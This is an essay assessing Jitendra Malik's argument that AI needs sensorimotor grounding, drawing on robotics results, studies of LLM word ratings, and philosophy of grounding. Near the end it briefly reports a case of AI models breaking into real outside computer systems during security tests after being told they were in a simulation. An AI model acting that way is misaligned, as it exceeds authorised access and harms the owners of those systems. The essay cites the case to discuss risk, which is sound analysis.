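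The most serious challenge to Malik's argument came from GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI did not build specially for robots. Soon after its release in September 2026, people connected it to robot arms and found that it could pick up blocks, slice cucumbers and copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in paint. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot control, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Astra specified the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models had mostly given robots high-level instructions for other software to carry out.

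This goes beyond what RT-2 showed, because a general model directed movement better than models trained to do so. It makes a strict version of Malik's order hard to defend for tasks where the robot can take its time, such as painting. But Astra pauses for seconds between movements, while RMA's policy issues a hundred commands a second and even the largest RT-2 managed one to three. A robot whose foot is slipping can't wait that long. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" at present, though its abilities had shocked people. Faster computers might close the gap, so slowness is a weaker objection than a missing ability would be.

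### "The real action"

Malik gave his view of the downward route in a post on 5 June 2026, before Astra's release. He wrote that "the real action is at the sensorimotor level" because contact, force and touch are central to what robots have to do. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and has long argued that AI systems should learn to predict the consequences of actions, agreed.

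RT-2's design supports Malik's point. The model takes in a camera image and an instruction but has no sense of touch, so it has to judge from a picture whether an object is slipping. Williams also describes generating movement as a bigger bottleneck than planning for many real tasks. But Malik's post makes a narrower claim than his 2021 essay. It is about what makes robotics difficult, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that a language model reasons well without a body.

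Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and went on to co-found Physical Intelligence, had made the case for VLAs in an interview that March. He said the Taylor Swift test made it clear that a developer could "bring in a lot of prior knowledge from LLMs" and connect it to a robot's movements. This addresses the shortage of robot data, a problem Malik himself stresses. A robot that already has the concept of a cup does not need thousands of demonstrations to learn which object is one. Hausman and Malik are partly talking about different stages of a task, Hausman about knowing which cup to fetch and Malik about holding it firmly enough not to drop it.

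LeCun's emphasis on prediction has some support from a newer kind of model. VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, predicts visual changes in the scene and works out its actions from them. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2 took first place on RoboDojo in October 2026 and succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time on real robot arms without extra training for them. Because its predictions are visual, the result supports LeCun's emphasis on prediction more than Malik's emphasis on touch.

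### Walking, kitchen work and driving in late 2026

The sensorimotor approach has worked best for walking. In *FastStair* (2026), a full-sized humanoid climbed 33 stairs at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou within 12 seconds, taking two at a time at high speed. The humanoid in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) went up and down six different real staircases, jumped on and off boxes and ran at two metres per second. In 2021, Malik's group was pleased that a four-legged robot got down a few trail steps 70 per cent of the time.

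Robots are further behind at kitchen work, which Malik used in 2023 to show how far they lag behind young people. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens in homes that were not in its training data, so robots can now work in some unfamiliar rooms. The American company Figure is spending a billion dollars to pay people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that its robots' success at chores had risen sixfold after one month. That is fast improvement, but it doesn't show that the robots are reliable, since a sixfold rise could be from 5 to 30 per cent or from 15 to 90. The spending suggests that Figure, like Malik, thinks data about physical activity is the scarce ingredient.

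Videos of robots in kitchens are poor evidence of how well the robots work. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) includes the example of a clip in which a robot arm puts a bagel in a toaster oven. The clip alone does not show how many attempts failed or whether a person was controlling the arm.

Malik made something close to a forecast about driving in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he was pessimistic about full autonomy in the near future. He warned of a "fallacy of the successful first step", in which solving half of a vision problem takes a minute and solving 99 per cent takes five years, while solving 99.99 per cent may not happen in one's lifetime. He thought motorway driving was quite solvable, but that an autopilot that worked in all conditions was not close.

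Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells driverless rides in several American cities. Malik's tone in 2020 would probably have led a listener to expect less, and the service shows that self-driving cars can be useful without handling every case. They do not yet meet his standard, because they operate only in chosen areas and cannot drive anywhere a person can.

His reason for pessimism about self-driving cars fits awkwardly with his later emphasis on touch. He worried about the roughly 0.01 per cent of cases that call for "quite sophisticated cognitive reasoning", such as guessing what a skateboarder will do next. A car rarely has to touch anything but the road, so driving avoids most of the difficulty with contact and force that makes kitchens hard for robots. If the remaining problem is knowing how people behave, a model trained on the internet's text and video might help, and that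 part of driving would favour the downward route.

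## Has the progress of language models refuted the argument?

Malik's other forecasts from 2020 bear more directly on language models than his forecast about driving. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he proposed testing machine intelligence with a list of about ten tasks rather than a single test, including handling objects, navigating and understanding visual scenes. His favourite language task was to read a novel and answer any question about it. He expected language to be "the hardest nut to crack" of these abilities.

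Malik was wrong to expect that vision and robotics would advance sooner than language and high-level thought. Language models can now read a whole novel and discuss it, while robots are still unreliable at housework. His reason was that vision and robotics had "known unknowns", meaning that he had a sense of which problems researchers needed to solve, whereas language and high-level thought also had "unknown unknowns". He allowed that some of these might be pleasant surprises, as deep learning had been for him.

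The mistake matters for his argument because, if language depends on what perception and action teach, one would expect machines to master it last. Malik could reply that language models took a shortcut by learning from people who had already done the perceiving and acting. That is probably true, but it concedes much of step 4, because it means a learner with only text can get at least some of the missing base second-hand.

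Malik's other forecasts are still open. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle but would not arrive within 20 years, which he called "a wild guess". That forecast runs until 2040. In the same interview, Fridman mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and AI proved it in November 2026. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Human-level AI therefore looks much closer for work done at a computer than for the physical tasks on Malik's list.

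Malik also called fears of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level ability across most tasks) within 10 or 20 years "really unwarranted". He said they came from "completely unrealistic models" of how fast the field would move. AGI may still not arrive by 2030 or 2040, but his reason for dismissing the fears now looks weak, because people who expected rapid progress in 2020 predicted the next six years better than he did.

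Malik wrote in his 2021 essay that LLMs had "as of yet" shown their power only in "narrow" settings. That is no longer true in the ordinary sense of "narrow", since the same model can now write software, prove theorems, translate and discuss a novel. Because he wrote "as of yet", these advances make his claim out of date but don't show that it was wrong in 2021. It still holds only as a criticism of LLMs' lack of physical skill.

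### What text can teach about the physical world

The main objection to step 4 is that people with bodies wrote the text. Thousands of stories mention someone reaching for oven gloves or dropping a hot pan. Few of them explain that metal carries heat to the hand, but a model predicts the next word better if it picks up the pattern. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of this view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), and write in a later summary that text "bears the world's imprint".

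The imprint is uneven, though, because people write a lot about what they feel and want but very little about how hard they grip a cup. If models learn what writers put into words, they should match people best on emotional meaning and worst on movement.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,400 English words that large groups of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet or other body parts. Four models from 2023 then rated the words under nearly the same instructions. Asking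 the models about their own experience of sensing or moving produced replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked about human experience instead.

People disagree about such ratings, so for each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

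| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of picturing and similar | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any success on the senses and movements. The other three models were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be weak because people write about it less often, or because concepts of movement depend more on having moved. Only the second explanation supports Malik, since better text could make up for a shortage of writing about movement, but the ratings do not distinguish between the two.

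Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues compared each with a text-only model from the same company and found that the gains in similarity to human ratings were largest on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because people can usually touch the things they can see. If so, learning from pictures that other people took brought a model closer to human ratings of touch, even though it had never touched anything.

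Images may not explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, since it was also newer and stronger in many ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as support for their main finding because DeepSeek-V3 also struggled with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 learned from text without images, so a text-only model can apparently reach GPT-4's level.

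The study is also a limited test of physical knowledge because it measures how closely a model's ratings resemble people's. A model could underrate the role of the feet in "pedal" and still have learned how a bicycle works. Xu and colleagues allow that a model could, in the limit, acquire sensory knowledge from language alone. They call this inefficient, since GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. This supports the claim that sensorimotor learning is a better way to acquire such knowledge, but not that it is the only way.

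In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already embedded in language. If language contains a great deal of it, it becomes harder to separate linguistic from embodied knowledge, or to say that a learner has "only" text.

Further training can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. They measured how closely the model's pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the score from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet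 the score for movements also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The model improved on words it had not trained on, which suggests that it already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how to use it. But its ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it with questions and answers instead of ratings. The extra training also came from people with bodies, so it was another way of relying on their experience. Before that training, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual words are had almost no relation to people's, even though it can take images as input.

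### A test of spatial knowledge

Word ratings provide little evidence about space, one of the notions that Malik thinks language took from perception and action. His Berkeley colleague Trevor Darrell describes a more direct test in his 2025 talk *The Future of Visual AI*. Image generators often put things in the wrong place. When prompted for a blue cube directly above a red cube with a vase to their left, one generator omitted the red cube or the vase. Darrell's team therefore had an LLM plan the picture first by turning the caption into a list of objects, each with numbers for the position and size of a box. The image generator then filled in the boxes. For a grey cat and an orange dog on the grass, the plan has two boxes of equal size side by side and a strip of grass along the bottom.

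One method put the cubes and the vase in the positions given in the caption. It also produced the right number of cats in a room, and a similar method for video made a bird fly from left to right as requested. Darrell recalls that around 2022, someone in computer vision would have said that LLMs were definitely not grounded in any real way. He now writes "Surprisingly so!" on his slides in answer to the question of whether they are.

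These results count against step 4 for simple spatial relations, because Darrell presents them as something text-only models know. However, the examples were selected, and flat boxes show where things belong but not what happens when they collide. In the same talk, Darrell warns that models without grounding often fill gaps with convincing but false details.

### Grounding in the senses and grounding in the world

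Malik and his critics do not always mean the same thing by grounding. The modern debate over grounding goes back to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone with no knowledge of any language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to what the senses detect. In *Language writ large*, a 2025 dialogue with ChatGPT, he still holds that LLMs completely lack this connection. He suggests that they may seem coherent because of constraints in language itself that show up at large scale.

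Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of grounding, two of which matter most here. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to a system's own representations of sensing and moving, as when "football" recalls the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it refers to, as "Paris" is linked to the city. The other three concern a word's relations to other words, the shared understanding between two speakers, and facts stored in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding does not by itself provide reference. It connects a word to a sensorimotor representation, but both are inside the system, and we still need to explain what makes that representation about anything outside.

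Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account of reference has two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world. The connection can be indirect, as people know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and instruments. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because that information helped the system succeed. They think LLMs can meet both conditions. Training text carries information about the world, and when developers train a model further to give accurate answers, the states that survive are those that help it get the facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Networks that learned only to predict legal moves in a board game came to represent the position on the board, and this representation affected the moves they predicted.

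If this is right, a step in Malik's argument fails. He calls LLMs castles in the air because they lack sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that they lack it and still hold that their words are connected to the world. In their later summary, they also write that a language model does not gain new powers of reference just because it is attached to a robot that carries out its commands. They are more interested in vision-language-action models (VLAs), whose training ties what the robot perceives and does to whether it succeeds.

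Wolfgang Stegemann objected to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory in a comment on the summary, arguing that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing. But they claim only that LLMs' internal states can be about things, not that LLMs understand anything. Even if the objection succeeded, it would not help Malik much, because it would apply equally to a robot that had learned by moving around.

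### Are today's models still text-only learners?

Steps 4 and 5 concern a learner that has only text, but few leading models still learn from text alone. Many also learn from images, and agents practise in software environments, where they write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Their success therefore does not show that text is enough. Malik could even say that developers made progress by adding some of the perception and interaction he had asked for.

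It is hard to tell how much those additions contributed. A clean test would compare two models of the same size trained on the same text, with only one also given images or practice. Xu and colleagues could not run such a test because the companies disclose so little about training.

Whether the additions count as sensorimotor depends on which part of Malik's view one applies, because a model that learns from photographs perceives something of the physical world but does not act in it. *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in The Gradient, argues that combining several kinds of data does not situate a model in a physical world, and that this approach is sure to fail in the near term to produce AI capable of things like sensorimotor reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's success with robot arms a year later makes that forecast look too confident, but the model paused for a long time between movements,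 so the forecast may still be partly right.

Practice in software meets Malik's point about causes but not his point about physics. A software agent changes something and observes the result, which is how Malik says a child learns to tell causes from correlations. But the agent acts on computer code, while the essay calls for acting "in a physical 4D world", meaning three dimensions of space plus time.

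A robot that practises in a realistic simulator should count as a sensorimotor learner, since Malik accepted simulated environments in 2020. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that learns only from demonstrations is a less clear case, because it processes images of real rooms and controls a real arm but learned from movements that people commanded. In this respect, a simulated robot that learns from its own mistakes is closer to sensorimotor learning than a real one that copies recordings.

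Malik could loosen the definition so that any environment counts, including software. Today's agents would then support the embodiment hypothesis, but the hypothesis would be mostly about interaction rather than bodies or the physical world. If he keeps the stricter definition, he has to accept that systems with little or no sensorimotor learning can prove major theorems and write complex software. That is strong evidence against step 5 as a claim about reasoning, but it barely affects the claim about physical skill.

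### Does a lack of physical skill limit the danger?

Although Malik thought AGI was far off, he said in the 2020 interview that "we need to be worried about AI today", and gave examples such as biased or unfair decisions, mistaken medical diagnoses and self-driving cars that kill pedestrians. An Uber test car had already killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He called that "a very dumb intelligence, which is still killing people". He saw safety as continuous work on systems already in use, and did not expect a problem to appear suddenly "on some day in 2079" and require a clever trick to solve.

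In his 2021 essay, Malik adds that language models carry "big risks" of inheriting the biases in the internet text they learn from, but he says he need not dwell on this because others have pointed it out. He does not return to AGI in the essay. In the abstract of his 2026 seminar, he calls for robots that can move around and handle things reliably in widely varying environments. He presents this as an engineering goal, though an unreliable robot in a home would also be dangerous.

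The embodiment hypothesis does not imply that a system with no physical skill can do little harm, and Malik does not draw that conclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests, after being given instructions that they were in a simulation. A model can do harm without a body because banks, hospitals and power companies depend on computers that it may be able to reach.

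Lack of physical skill prevents a model from causing some harms without help. A model that cannot handle laboratory equipment needs a person or a capable robot to do so, which gives other people a chance to notice and intervene. But the software in the Uber car was dangerous because it controlled a heavy vehicle, and an agent that breaks into computers is dangerous because it has network access. In both cases, the danger depends more on what the system can control than on whether it learned by moving through the world. Malik's advice to worry about systems already in use has therefore held up better than his confidence that more general AI was far away.
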